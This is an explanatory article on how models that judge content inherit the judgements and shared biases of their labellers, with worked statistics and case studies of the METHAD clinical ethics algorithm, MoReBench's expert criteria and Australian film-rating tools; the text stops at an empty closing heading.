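# Ethics boards, users and averaged experts as sources of training labels for models that judge content

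## How a model takes over the judgements of the people who label its data

A content-judgement model assigns a score or category to a text, an image, a video or a description of an action. The score or category can indicate how toxic a comment is, whether a film suits a twelve-year-old, or whether an act was wrong. Social media platforms use these models to decide which posts to hide, and AI companies use them to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One kind, the reward model, scores a chatbot's replies, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score higher.

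Developers usually train a model on labelled examples rather than writing the standard of judgement into it. People attach a judgement, called a label, to each example, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional safety classifier this way. Staff put together thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written policy, and the classifier learns a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, without being given the policy. If the people who applied the policy read it too strictly on some subject, the classifier can't correct their labels against the policy text.

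Newer models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard take a policy as input along with the content and reason about how the policy applies. Human labels still matter. OpenAI began building the internal version by rewarding a model for matching the correct judgements of human experts, and it found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform models that work from a written policy.

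### Where labels come from

A label source is the people or institution whose judgements become the labels, plus the procedure they use to judge. Five sources are common.

- Boards are standing bodies that decide cases under a mandate, such as a hospital's ethics committee, an age-rating office or a platform's appeals board. They usually deliberate and decide as a body.
- Panels of experts, for instance doctors, rate each item separately, and the developer averages their ratings.
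- Crowd workers earn a small sum per item on an online marketplace, usually without special training in the subject. Many toxicity datasets rest on their work.
- Communities vote on posts or on people's conduct for their own purposes, and developers collect the results afterwards.
- Users of a product press thumbs up or thumbs down, or report a post, with no labelling task in mind.

Turning these people's judgements into a finished dataset takes several steps. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. In their account, a team picks the items and writes guidelines, recruits raters and gathers their answers, checks the quality, and then either repairs the data or settles on final labels. Each step involves choices that can change the labels, and published papers leave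 out many of those choices.

### What training does with the ratings

Suppose ten people read a comment. Three call it offensive, which counts as 1, and seven do not, which counts as 0. The model has to give the comment one number, f. Under squared error, the penalty for each rating is the square of the gap between f and that rating, so the total is 3(1 − f)² + 7f². The total is 3 at f = 0 and 2.5 at f = 0.5. It is lowest, at 2.1, when f = 0.3, which is the average of the ten ratings.

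Log loss, the other common penalty, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's answer, and it has its lowest point at the same place. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove a general form of this. If p is the share of raters who chose an answer and q is the probability the model gives it, the gradient (which sets the direction of each adjustment) averages q − p, which is zero only when the two are equal. They also show that drawing one rater's answer at random on each pass through the data has the same expected objective as using the full spread of answers. A dataset with a single rating per item can therefore still pull a model towards the average, because the model pools similar items.

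So a model that has enough data and enough capacity approaches the average rating given the content. Now write each rating as a sum:

rating = t(x) + b(x) + e

Here x is the content, t(x) is the score it should get, b(x) is the error that raters share on content of this kind, and e is the part that varies from one rating to the next and averages out to zero. The average rating is then t(x) + b(x), and the model learns this average. Training cannot separate the two terms because the ratings contain only their sum. If raters as a group score swearing between friends 0.2 too high, the model learns to score it 0.2 too high as well. More ratings from the same people make the model reproduce this error more precisely.

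In practice, a model can exaggerate its labellers' preferences as well as copy them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language models acting as evaluators preferred the more structured reply 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. It looked for the source of these preferences in the training data of widely used reward models, and concludes that standard training magnifies slight regularities in what people preferred. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found sociodemographic biases in reward models, and no evidence that examples in the prompt could steer the models away from them.

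### Bias needs a standard

The term b(x) is undefined until someone has fixed t(x). *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) calls a judge biased when the judge's average judgement differs from the average value of the criterion, the quantity being judged. If the criterion is the number of coins in a jar, anyone can count them, but no count settles whether a joke about a religion is acceptable. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, points out that descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, has well-established datasets, while there is no broadly applicable ground truth for the norms that moral theories endorse. Much the same holds for toxicity, where Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, allow that a comment may have no correct label.

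Developers then have to choose a target standard, the judgement that the model is meant to reproduce. It can be a written code, a profession's view or the view of a named population. Suppose 30% of a country's adults find the joke offensive, but 60% of the religion's followers do. A label of 0.30 is exact if the target is the adults' view and 0.30 too low if the target is the followers' view. If the target is a platform rule that forbids only threats, the right label is 0, so 0.30 is too high. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that values are relative to somebody, so whoever builds or tests a model ought to state which values they mean and whose. Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, set out a procedure for this in which developers use a study of the application to choose their definition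 of bias before they collect any evaluation data.

Even when developers choose a good target, the labels they collect may measure something else. Developers want the probability that an average reader would find a comment toxic. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers usually collect the probability that a rater with limited time and attention finds it toxic. More time and context would remove some of the disagreement between raters, but the rest comes from differences of belief and would remain.

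### Random error and systematic bias

Random error is variation between ratings that cancels out as more independent ratings are averaged. Systematic bias is a shared departure from the target standard, and averaging does not remove it. In most panels, the raters' mistakes are partly independent and partly shared, and a short formula covers every degree of overlap.

Take n ratings of one item. Each has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The variance of the sum contains n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

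s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With s² = 1 and r = 0, the variance falls from 1 with one rater to 0.1 with ten, and it keeps falling as more are added. With r = 0.3, it falls to 0.37 with ten raters and 0.307 with a hundred, and it never goes below 0.3, so adding raters beyond the first ten reduces it very little.

Together, n raters whose judgements are correlated at r do as well as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent raters. At r = 0.3, ten raters do as well as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more raters can't raise that figure above about 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) established the principle that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller set of independent ones.

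Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates the lasting leanings of a panel's judges from their momentary slips. Twelve judges have had such similar training that their leanings correlate at 0.9, while their slips are independent. Averaging their scores cuts the error from slips to 0.29 of one judge's, but it reduces the error from leanings only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent judges would. The panel's scores are therefore very steady but almost as biased as any one member's. Averaging does not reduce a leaning at all if every judge who could have sat on the panel shares it.

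### When the labels are yes or no

Many labels are a plain yes or no, and there the errors come in two forms. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable items that raters mark as offensive. Let b be the false-negative rate, the share of offensive items that they let pass (a fixed number here, unlike the function b(x) above). If the true rate of offensive items is p, raters mark p(1 − b) of all items correctly as offensive and (1 − p)a wrongly. Added together, this is the rate that the model learns:

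a + (1 − a − b)p

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) uses this relation, in different notation, to test whether a dataset's label errors are equally common in both classes. Errors at equal rates below one half pull all learned probabilities towards 50% but don't move any across it, so under mild conditions the classifier's yes-or-no decisions stay the same. Unequal rates can move items near 50% to the other side, which changes the decisions on those items.

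The problem is worse when raters' error rates also differ between groups of speakers. For example, posts in two dialects may be offensive equally often, but raters may know one dialect less well and more often mistake its harmless phrases for insults.

| | Familiar dialect | Unfamiliar dialect |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of offensive posts (p) | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate (b) | 10% | 10% |
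| False-positive rate (a) | 5% | 15% |
| Rate the model learns | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Share of "offensive" labels that are wrong | 33% | 60% |

A text model can recognise a dialect from its words, so it learns the two rates separately and treats the unfamiliar dialect as much more offensive. With a cut-off at a learned score of 50%, the model flags posts in the unfamiliar dialect once their true probability of being offensive passes 47%, but flags posts in the familiar dialect only above 53%. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured racial gaps of this kind in real toxicity labels.

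Testing the model on more labels from the same raters will not reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same errors. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a small example of how such a test can mislead. One group's labels are all correct, and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. When tested on these labels, a classifier trained to treat the groups equally appears to find half of the positive cases in each group. It actually finds half in the correctly labelled group and two thirds in the other.

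### Mean, majority vote and soft label

In the cases described so far, the developer trains the model on each individual rating. More often, the developer first combines an item's ratings into one label, which is called aggregation. The method used to combine them matters a good deal.

The mean rating of the comment that 30% of raters find offensive is 0.30 on average with any number of raters, and it tends to get closer to 0.30 as raters are added. Under majority voting, five randomly drawn raters label the comment offensive about 16% of the time, and twenty-five do so less than 2% of the time. A model that learns from majority labels therefore approaches a score of 0.16 with five raters and nearly zero with twenty-five, so adding raters moves its score further from 0.30.

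Whether a majority vote is wrong to discard the minority's labels depends on the target standard. If each post has one correct label and the raters make independent errors, the vote corrects many of them. When each rater wrongly marks 15% of harmless posts, a majority of three wrongly marks only 6%. But if the raters all misread the same phrases, they are wrong on the same posts, and even a majority of three hundred wrongly marks 15%. If the target is a population's view, the minority's labels are not errors.

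A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer, for example 0.3 offensive and 0.7 not offensive. For yes-or-no questions this equals the mean, and with more categories it preserves the whole spread of answers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes soft labels as especially natural where the correct answer is subjective. It contrasts them with majority voting, which some developers refine by giving more weight to raters they estimate to be reliable.

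*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the same kind of model trained on soft labels and on majority labels. The tasks were rating politeness, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying photographs that people find hard to classify. Soft labels reduced the distance between the model's predictions and the raters' actual spread of answers by an average of 32% on a standard measure. On politeness, both versions picked the majority's answer 52% of the time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no difference. The advantage has conditions, though. In the theoretical model in *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022), methods that use every label learn faster if they represent the labelling process faithfully or can learn it, while methods that use combined labels are slower but more robust.

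Soft labels do not correct biases that raters share. When raters misread text in an unfamiliar dialect, a soft label preserves their misreadings as well as their honest disagreements.

### What agreement measures

Teams that build datasets mostly judge quality by inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same item the same label. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high when a category is rare. If two raters each flag 5 comments out of 100 and only 2 of their choices overlap, they still agree on 94 comments, the 2 they both flagged and the 92 they both passed. Two raters who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. In this example it is (94 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

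Correcting for chance agreement can also mislead. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), pairs of raters agreed on 95% of reviews on average, but their kappa was only moderate because one label was far more common than the other. A measure less sensitive to that imbalance gave 0.945.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that researchers take high agreement to mean that the instructions were clear and the raters understood them alike. That is a reasonable inference about reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats. Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat reliability as evidence of validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it was supposed to capture, since raters can agree while they all misread the concept or follow an unclear instruction in the same way. In terms of the earlier sum, high agreement shows that e is small but doesn't measure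 b(x), and a shared bias can even raise agreement.

Three experts and five crowd workers rated each of the 1,600 machine-written news summaries in one dataset for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) calculated how reliable each panel's average was. On coherence, both averages were fairly reliable, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers. But the two averages hardly correlated with each other, at between 0.01 and 0.07 depending on the quality rated. A language model that scored the same summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. Making the model 64 times larger raised its agreement with the experts but did not change its agreement with the crowd workers.

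The reason for the split is unknown. The experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, so the split may be due to this procedure as much as to their expertise. The panels were also judging the quality of summaries, which is not a moral question. Still, a team that had hired only one of the panels would have seen a good reliability figure and no sign that the other panel's ratings would differ.

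Asking a rater the same question again some weeks later takes little effort and helps to distinguish mistakes from firmly held views. A rater who gives a different answer has probably made a mistake, though opinions can also change. Few researchers use this check. Harvey and colleagues report that, of more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics, 56 included such a test.

### Four routes for bias

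Bias enters a label through who judges, which items they see, what they are asked and how their answers are combined.

The shared term b(x) depends on which people are chosen as judges. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which crowd workers from 50 countries scored the same social media comments, and the raters' nationality significantly affected how hateful they found the comments.

The way a team selects items can distort a dataset even when every label is right. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets. At that rate, a team would have to label more than 330,000 random tweets to find 10,000 harmful ones, so teams search by keyword or inflammatory topic instead. The words they searched for then turn up mostly in toxic examples, and the model learns to treat those words as signs of toxicity.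 The way a team prepares the items matters too. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had asked crowd workers how clear websites' terms of service were. Stripping out the web formatting risked losing the bold type and font sizes that affect clarity, but leaving the code in made the text hard to read.

The wording of a question can shift raters' answers, and so can the length of the passage they judge. Another interviewee was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and her team chose to judge longer passages because they expected raters to agree more often. As a result, when lawyers repeated a remark about a woman's sexual wishes three times in one exchange, it counted only once. This made the measurement worse because, as she noted, repetition is part of what sways a listener.

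Balayn and Bozzon tested how well a classifier trained on majority votes predicts the opinions of people who disagree with the majority. They used 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten crowd workers, and trained a simple classifier on the majority label. It predicted the opinions of workers who usually sided with the majority far better than those of workers who often dissented. A second classifier, which also received each worker's age, gender and education, predicted the dissenters' opinions better than the first, but still not as well as the majority's. Its accuracy was also less even across age, gender and education groups, though some of those groups were tiny. The dataset had 1,862 workers between 18 and 30 but only 30 over 60.

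## Medical ethicists and ethics committees as teachers of an advisory algorithm

A clinical ethics committee advises hospital staff, patients and families when they disagree about whether a treatment is right. Its members know the field and discuss each case in detail, so they ought to make better teachers for a model than crowd workers. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein et al., 2022) describes an attempt to reproduce such committees' advice. The prototype, METHAD, takes a numerical description of a case and returns a score between 0 (strongly against the proposed treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour).

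### Twenty values for each patient

Meier and colleagues built METHAD on principlism, an approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979. It has four principles: beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice. The team left justice out of METHAD because theories of fair distribution conflict and national health systems follow different ones, so the user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

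Staff, ideally together with the patient, enter up to twenty values. They start with the patient's present health and what would probably happen without the treatment. For beneficence, they estimate how much the treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and how likely each gain is. The patient can move a slider to show whether length or quality of life matters more. For non-maleficence, they estimate possible losses in the same way and add the patient's willingness to take the risk.

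To assess autonomy, staff record whether the patient is an adult and rate, on a four-step scale, how capable the patient is of making the decision. If that capacity is impaired, they also rate how well an advance directive (instructions the patient wrote earlier) fits the present decision, or how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. When nobody knows the patient's wishes, METHAD is supposed to rely on benefit and harm alone.

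### A network of weighted links

These values enter a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something people can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. Every link between nodes has a weight. With a positive weight, a rise in one node pushes the next node up, and with a negative weight it pushes the next node down. The map runs in steps, and at each step a node takes the weighted sum of the nodes that influence it:

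aⱼ(t + 1) = S(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ(t))

Here aᵢ(t) is the value of node i at step t, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from node i to node j, and S is an S-shaped function that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The steps repeat until the values settle, and the final value of the output node is the recommendation.

The ethicists on the team advised on which concepts to include and which to connect. A genetic algorithm then set the weights of the 54 links. It started with a pool of random sets of weights and picked those whose outputs came closest to the labels. It combined these into new sets, occasionally changed some weights at random, and repeated the process until the results stopped improving. Anyone can read the finished weights and check whether, for instance, capacity strengthens autonomy.

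### Where the answers came from

Meier and colleagues considered three sources of labels. They rejected court judgments because judges weigh matters irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because a survey cannot convey the detail of a clinical case. They chose cases of the kind that come before ethics committees. They collected 69 of these from seven published collections rather than from their own hospital, to avoid the habits of one region.

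METHAD learned from textbook authors and from one group's forecasts of committee decisions, not directly from real committees. Often the case collection already favoured a solution, and the team used it as the label. Where it did not, the institute's own ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide. Each case has a single target value, so the labels do not record any disagreement among the ethicists.

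### One case from input to recommendation

Suppose a patient with full capacity to decide refuses a treatment that would save her life, as some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. Staff enter her capacity into METHAD, along with a large and likely gain in life expectancy and very little risk. In the first steps, the medical benefit moves the output sharply towards treatment. Her refusal then lowers the output through the autonomy node, and METHAD finally recommends that doctors do not intervene. Most ethicists would agree, even if the patient is certain to die without the treatment.

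METHAD at first scored such cases 0.3 to 0.6 above the labels, wrongly favouring treatment of competent patients against their will. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, traces the error to the choice of cases. In the vast majority, the patient wanted the medically best treatment, so autonomy and benefit supported the same decision.

A simplified formula shows why this matters. Let the output be S(4B − kR), where B is the medical benefit from 0 to 1, R is 1 if a competent patient refuses and 0 otherwise, and S equals 0.5 when its input is zero. With B = 1, a refusal brings the output below 0.5 only if k is greater than 4. When R = 0, k does not affect the output, so the algorithm cannot learn from those cases how large k should be. It can learn this only from refusals of very beneficial treatment, and the training set had few of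 them.

The team reduced the error by adding variations of cases in which autonomy decides the outcome. This selection effect was easy to notice because the correct answer in these cases is well known.

### How closely METHAD matched its teachers

The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, using three different splits and ten training runs for each. Scores of 0.5 or more counted as approval. On the training cases, METHAD's output matched the labels 92% of the time, and its scores were off by 0.11 on average. On the test cases, the match rate fell to 75% and the average error rose to 0.23.

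| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Not counting any added variations, the algorithm was trained on 46 cases (two thirds of 69), fewer than the number of weights it had to set, so a gap between training and test results is unsurprising. The figures for single categories are very uncertain, especially the one for mental health. The overall 75% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always gave the more common answer would match at least half the labels. Meier considers 75% a good result for a pilot but far too low for clinical use.

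### What training on agreed cases leaves out

IEAI's *METHAD* (2024), the project page of the Munich institute that funded the work, describes a plan to use test cases with "a common understanding about the permissible resolutions".

Earlier work made the same choice. In 2006 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen published a system for a single dilemma, whether staff should accept or challenge a patient's refusal of beneficial treatment. It learned by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Under the rule it found, staff should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a great benefit. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) describes the Andersons' later GenEth as a generalised version of this system.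 The Andersons explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, that they learned their principle from a type of dilemma on which experts in ethics have clear intuitions.

Cases on which committees agree give consistent labels, but they may not settle where approval should begin. Suppose all committees approve a painful treatment if its chance of success is above 60%, all reject it below 10%, and they disagree in between. If a developer keeps only the agreed cases, a rule that approves treatment above 15% matches every label, and so does a rule that approves it above 55%. The two rules give opposite advice at 30%, where a doctor would want help. Testing on more agreed cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because both rules would get every case right.

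Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, find METHAD's training cases rather obvious and doubt that the same trade-offs carry over to hard ones. Their example of a hard case is Charlie Gard, a British infant whose case raised the question of whether a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life could justify three months of painful intensive care. They allow that such cases may have no single right solution, and that an algorithm could still help by showing which weights lead to which decision.

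Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also argue that a model trained on committees' verdicts can at best equal the committees. A model that detects lung cancer can outperform radiologists because later tests reveal which early scans the radiologists misread, but ethics has no such test. They mention a partial solution, which is to pool the verdicts of many committees. A model could then become more accurate than any one committee, because pooling reduces random errors, though not shared ones.

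### How steady committees and philosophers are

The size of those random errors depends on how often different committees would decide the same case differently. The best-known evidence concerns research ethics committees, which judge proposed studies rather than the care of a patient. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how committees handled the same observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for a shortened review, but only ten sites granted one. Another 31 required a full review, one exempted the study from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants.

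Most of this disagreement was about procedure, and only one site rejected the study. But a model trained on that site's decisions would have learned that the study was too dangerous to run, even though the other sites treated it as fairly harmless. Clinical ethics committees may be more or less consistent than these sites, but these figures are a reason to collect labels from several committees.

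Individual experts' answers also vary with how a question is asked. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. In one well-known pair of scenarios, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by diverting it towards one person and in the other by pushing one person into its path. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they have just considered the push. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the other groups, and it also affected the philosophers' support for the general principles behind the cases.

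In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a test of framing that described the same outcomes as either lives saved or deaths. The philosophers were no less susceptible to the wording than other academics. Making them wait and think about other ways of describing the case did not help, and neither did familiarity with the problem or expertise on the issue.

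Trolley problems are artificial, and a committee that discusses a real patient may be harder to sway. The way cases are presented still matters when collecting labels. If each ethicist sees the cases in a different random order, the order effects become largely random error, but if all of them see the same order, the effects become a shared bias. METHAD has only one value per case, so its users cannot tell which of these errors it contains. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues point out that researchers may need to test whether an intuition survives irrelevant changes of framing before building on it.

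### Objections to METHAD and the reply

METHAD drew more than two dozen published commentaries. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, argue that it leans towards intervention because its output has no neutral midpoint. A yes-or-no reading turns a score of 0.51 into advice to treat, even though the algorithm is close to undecided. Counting 0.5 itself as approval can add few approvals, because exact ties are rare on a continuous scale. They also object that METHAD considers outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms, and leaves out fairness. The early errors on competent refusals fit this complaint, since they all favoured treatment. Finally, Coin and Dubljević worry that many inputs are subjective, so two users could get different advice about the same patient.

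Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, reject the decision to leave out justice, because unequal access to care already shapes the cases an algorithm would handle. They want the training data to come from the values of patients, families and communities. This would change the standard the algorithm is trained to match. METHAD is designed to reproduce what advisory bodies usually recommend, and even a perfect copy could differ from what patients think is right.

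Scholars of disability question the committees' own judgement. Mukherjee, Tarsney and Kirschner (2022), in *If Not Now, Then When?*, argue that ableism persists in bioethics, especially through the practice of clinical ethics, and can bias health care decisions. Binkley, Reynolds and Shuman, in *From the Eyeball Test to the Algorithm*, cite qualitative evidence that subjective judgements about other people's quality of life are wrong more often than not. Neither paper is about METHAD, but quality of life is one of its main inputs. If staff rate a disabled patient's quality of life lower than the patient does, life-prolonging treatment looks less worthwhile. Labels from ethicists who make the same mistake would train the algorithm to treat the low rating as correct.

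Meier and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities. They therefore recommend that patients help enter the values, and they let users choose a questionnaire that suits the illness. These measures help when the algorithm advises on a living patient, but they could not help with the training cases, because the team had to work out the values from published descriptions and could not ask the patients.

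In *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), their reply to commentaries on METHAD, Meier and colleagues separate criticism of how they developed the system from the wider question of whether anyone should use such systems. Their original article had already ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future and suggested teaching and informal guidance instead. Four years later, Meier still thinks that real ethical decisions are best left to humans for now.

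### Criteria instead of verdicts

Much of the trouble so far comes from asking experts for a verdict. Developers can instead ask them what a good answer should take into account. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects experts' criteria of this kind for 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about everyday life and others about choices an AI system might face when acting on its own. The collection is meant to test language models, but developers can also use such criteria to train them.

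Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might require a response to identify a person the decision affects, or to explain how two conflicting duties relate to each other. Its author weighted it from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). Another expert then reviewed the list and could edit or add criteria. A language model checks which criteria a response meets. The response scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it meets all the negative criteria and none of the positive ones.

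The experts did not have to agree on what to do, so hard cases could be included. Chiu and colleagues checked whether the criteria favoured one conclusion by having experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments had almost the same average score, at 0.53 and 0.55. With only 30 cases, this test could miss a modest bias, and it could also miss biases that favour one side in some dilemmas and the other side elsewhere.

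The experts' outlook can still affect scoring through their choice of criteria. About 83% of them came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. If none of them thought of a consideration, a response that raises it earns no credit. A reviewer can help by adding missing points, but this doesn't reduce the influence of one philosopher's peculiar demands, as averaging would.

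The wording of the criteria also mattered a great deal. Models knew of many considerations that they left out when they answered the dilemmas freely. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human lists, and those from much smaller models covered 81.2% to 86.2%. Strong models had scored only about 60 to 75 on their free answers, which had looked like evidence of weak moral reasoning, and the smaller models had scored below 60.

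Zhu and Lazar then looked at pairs of criteria, one written by a philosopher and one by a model, that made the same or nearly the same moral point. They scored the same responses against both, and the responses met the model's version 89.4% of the time and the philosopher's version 81.4% of the time. The philosophers often added conditions, such as asking for a solution that was both suitable and humane, so a response could raise the main point and still fail the criterion.

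MoReBench's instructions required criteria to reflect what most good responses would include. Zhu and Lazar had one language model check all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and a second model review the proposed changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

That rise shows how far the original scores depended on wording, but it does not establish that the models reason well. More general criteria are easier to meet, and the instructions also asked for criteria specific to each dilemma, so some of the detail removed in the rewriting may have served a purpose. The new criteria also separate models less sharply. Of the 4,581 rewritten criteria with positive weights, the two small models in the comparison both met 3,780. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and accept that a model that does well on them may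 still fail in messier situations.

This kind of dispute would be hard to have over METHAD's labels. A target of 0.6 doesn't show whether the ethicist thought the patient's wishes were unclear or the benefit was too small, so a critic can only propose another number. With written criteria, critics can find the requirement they consider unreasonable, revise it and measure how much the scores change.

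## Age-rating boards and the tools calibrated to their decisions

An age-rating board rates hundreds of titles a year under a written code and publishes every rating, whereas METHAD had 69 cases to learn from, and its developers had to predict some of the answers themselves. Because the board's ratings are public, anyone who watches the films can check how closely a tool's ratings match them. The Australian government has made such checks since 2015.

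### The Australian Board and its standard

Films and computer games generally need a rating before anyone can sell or show them in Australia. The main ratings run from G (general) through PG (parental guidance) and M (mature, not recommended for under-15s) to MA 15+ and R 18+, which restrict access by age. The Classification Board can also refuse to classify a title, which means no one can sell or show it. Each rated title carries consumer advice, a short warning such as "Strong violence".

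In its annual report for 2024–25, the Classification Board (2025) explains that members watch the film and judge the impact of six elements: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. A film with a very mild impact gets a G, one with a moderate impact an M and one with a high impact an R 18+. Members also consider context and treatment. The Korean crime film *I, the Executioner* shows large pools of blood but got an M, partly because the blood appears in still photographs on phones and screens.

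By law, members must also consider "the standards of morality, decency and propriety generally accepted by reasonable adults". The Board must therefore judge what the community accepts, and its claim to know this rests largely on having members who are meant to be broadly representative of Australians. In 2024–25 it had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members, plus temporary members who worked a total of about 91 days.

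Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) adds that few people complain about the Board's decisions and that community consultations have gone well. A low number of complaints is weak evidence that the public agrees with the Board, because most people who disagree with a rating never complain. A public consultation in 2024 confirmed earlier findings that the classification scheme had not kept pace with community standards, and the government then began the first complete update of the guidelines since 1995. A tool that matched the Board perfectly would have reproduced any gap between the old guidelines and the public's views.

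The published ratings also hide disagreement. According to the Department of Communications and the Arts' *Evaluation of the IARC pilot* (2016), Board members reach many decisions by compromise or majority rather than unanimously. A film rated M after a split decision gets the same label as one that every member agreed to rate M.

### Rules adjusted to match the Board

Four tools can now issue Australian ratings without a Board member seeing the title. Netflix and Amazon each have one for their own streaming services, the media company Spherex has one for its clients' films, and the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) has one for online and mobile games. Their ratings legally count as the Board's own, but the Board can revoke and replace them.

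Tools calibrated to a rating board's decisions may rely on programmed rules rather than a trained classifier. Australian Classification's *Industry classifications* describes tools that apply "algorithms and logic rules" based on the classification criteria, using input from a person or an AI system. According to the agency's *Develop and use a classification tool*, the government helps companies program this logic and update it when checks reveal problems. When the Australian Government approved the Spherex tool, it had been working with the company on the tool's parameters since 2020.

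The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC, 2019) announced that Netflix would produce its British ratings by combining manual tagging with an automated rating algorithm. *Netflix adds BBFC rating to all UK content* (Roseveare, 2020) reports that Netflix staff watched the entire catalogue, tagged sex scenes, violence and foul language, and fed the tags into the algorithm. In such a system, a tagger may call a fight moderate when a board would call it strong, or a rule may turn a correct tag into the wrong rating.

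Australia tested its Netflix tool from December 2016 to May 2018. In the first phase, government assessors watched 119 titles and recommended a rating and consumer advice for each. The Board decided what each title should have received, and Netflix used the results to revise the tool. The government chose 82 of the 119 titles to test particular changes, rather than at random. The government looked for patterns, such as elements whose impact the tool consistently overrated, and took later titles from those the tool had rated since its latest revision.

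This works much like training, with the Board's decisions as labels, except that people diagnosed the errors and rewrote the tool's logic until it reproduced those decisions. They could correct a rule after seeing a handful of films, whereas a statistical model would need many examples. However, they could also miss any pattern they did not think to look for.

For the second phase, assessors audited 127 titles drawn at random from 473 new decisions. Netflix had not tuned the tool on these titles, so they were a fair test of how well it matched the Board. The tool gave 117 titles the same rating as the Board, five a rating one step higher and five a rating one step lower.

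### A test that forgave only strictness

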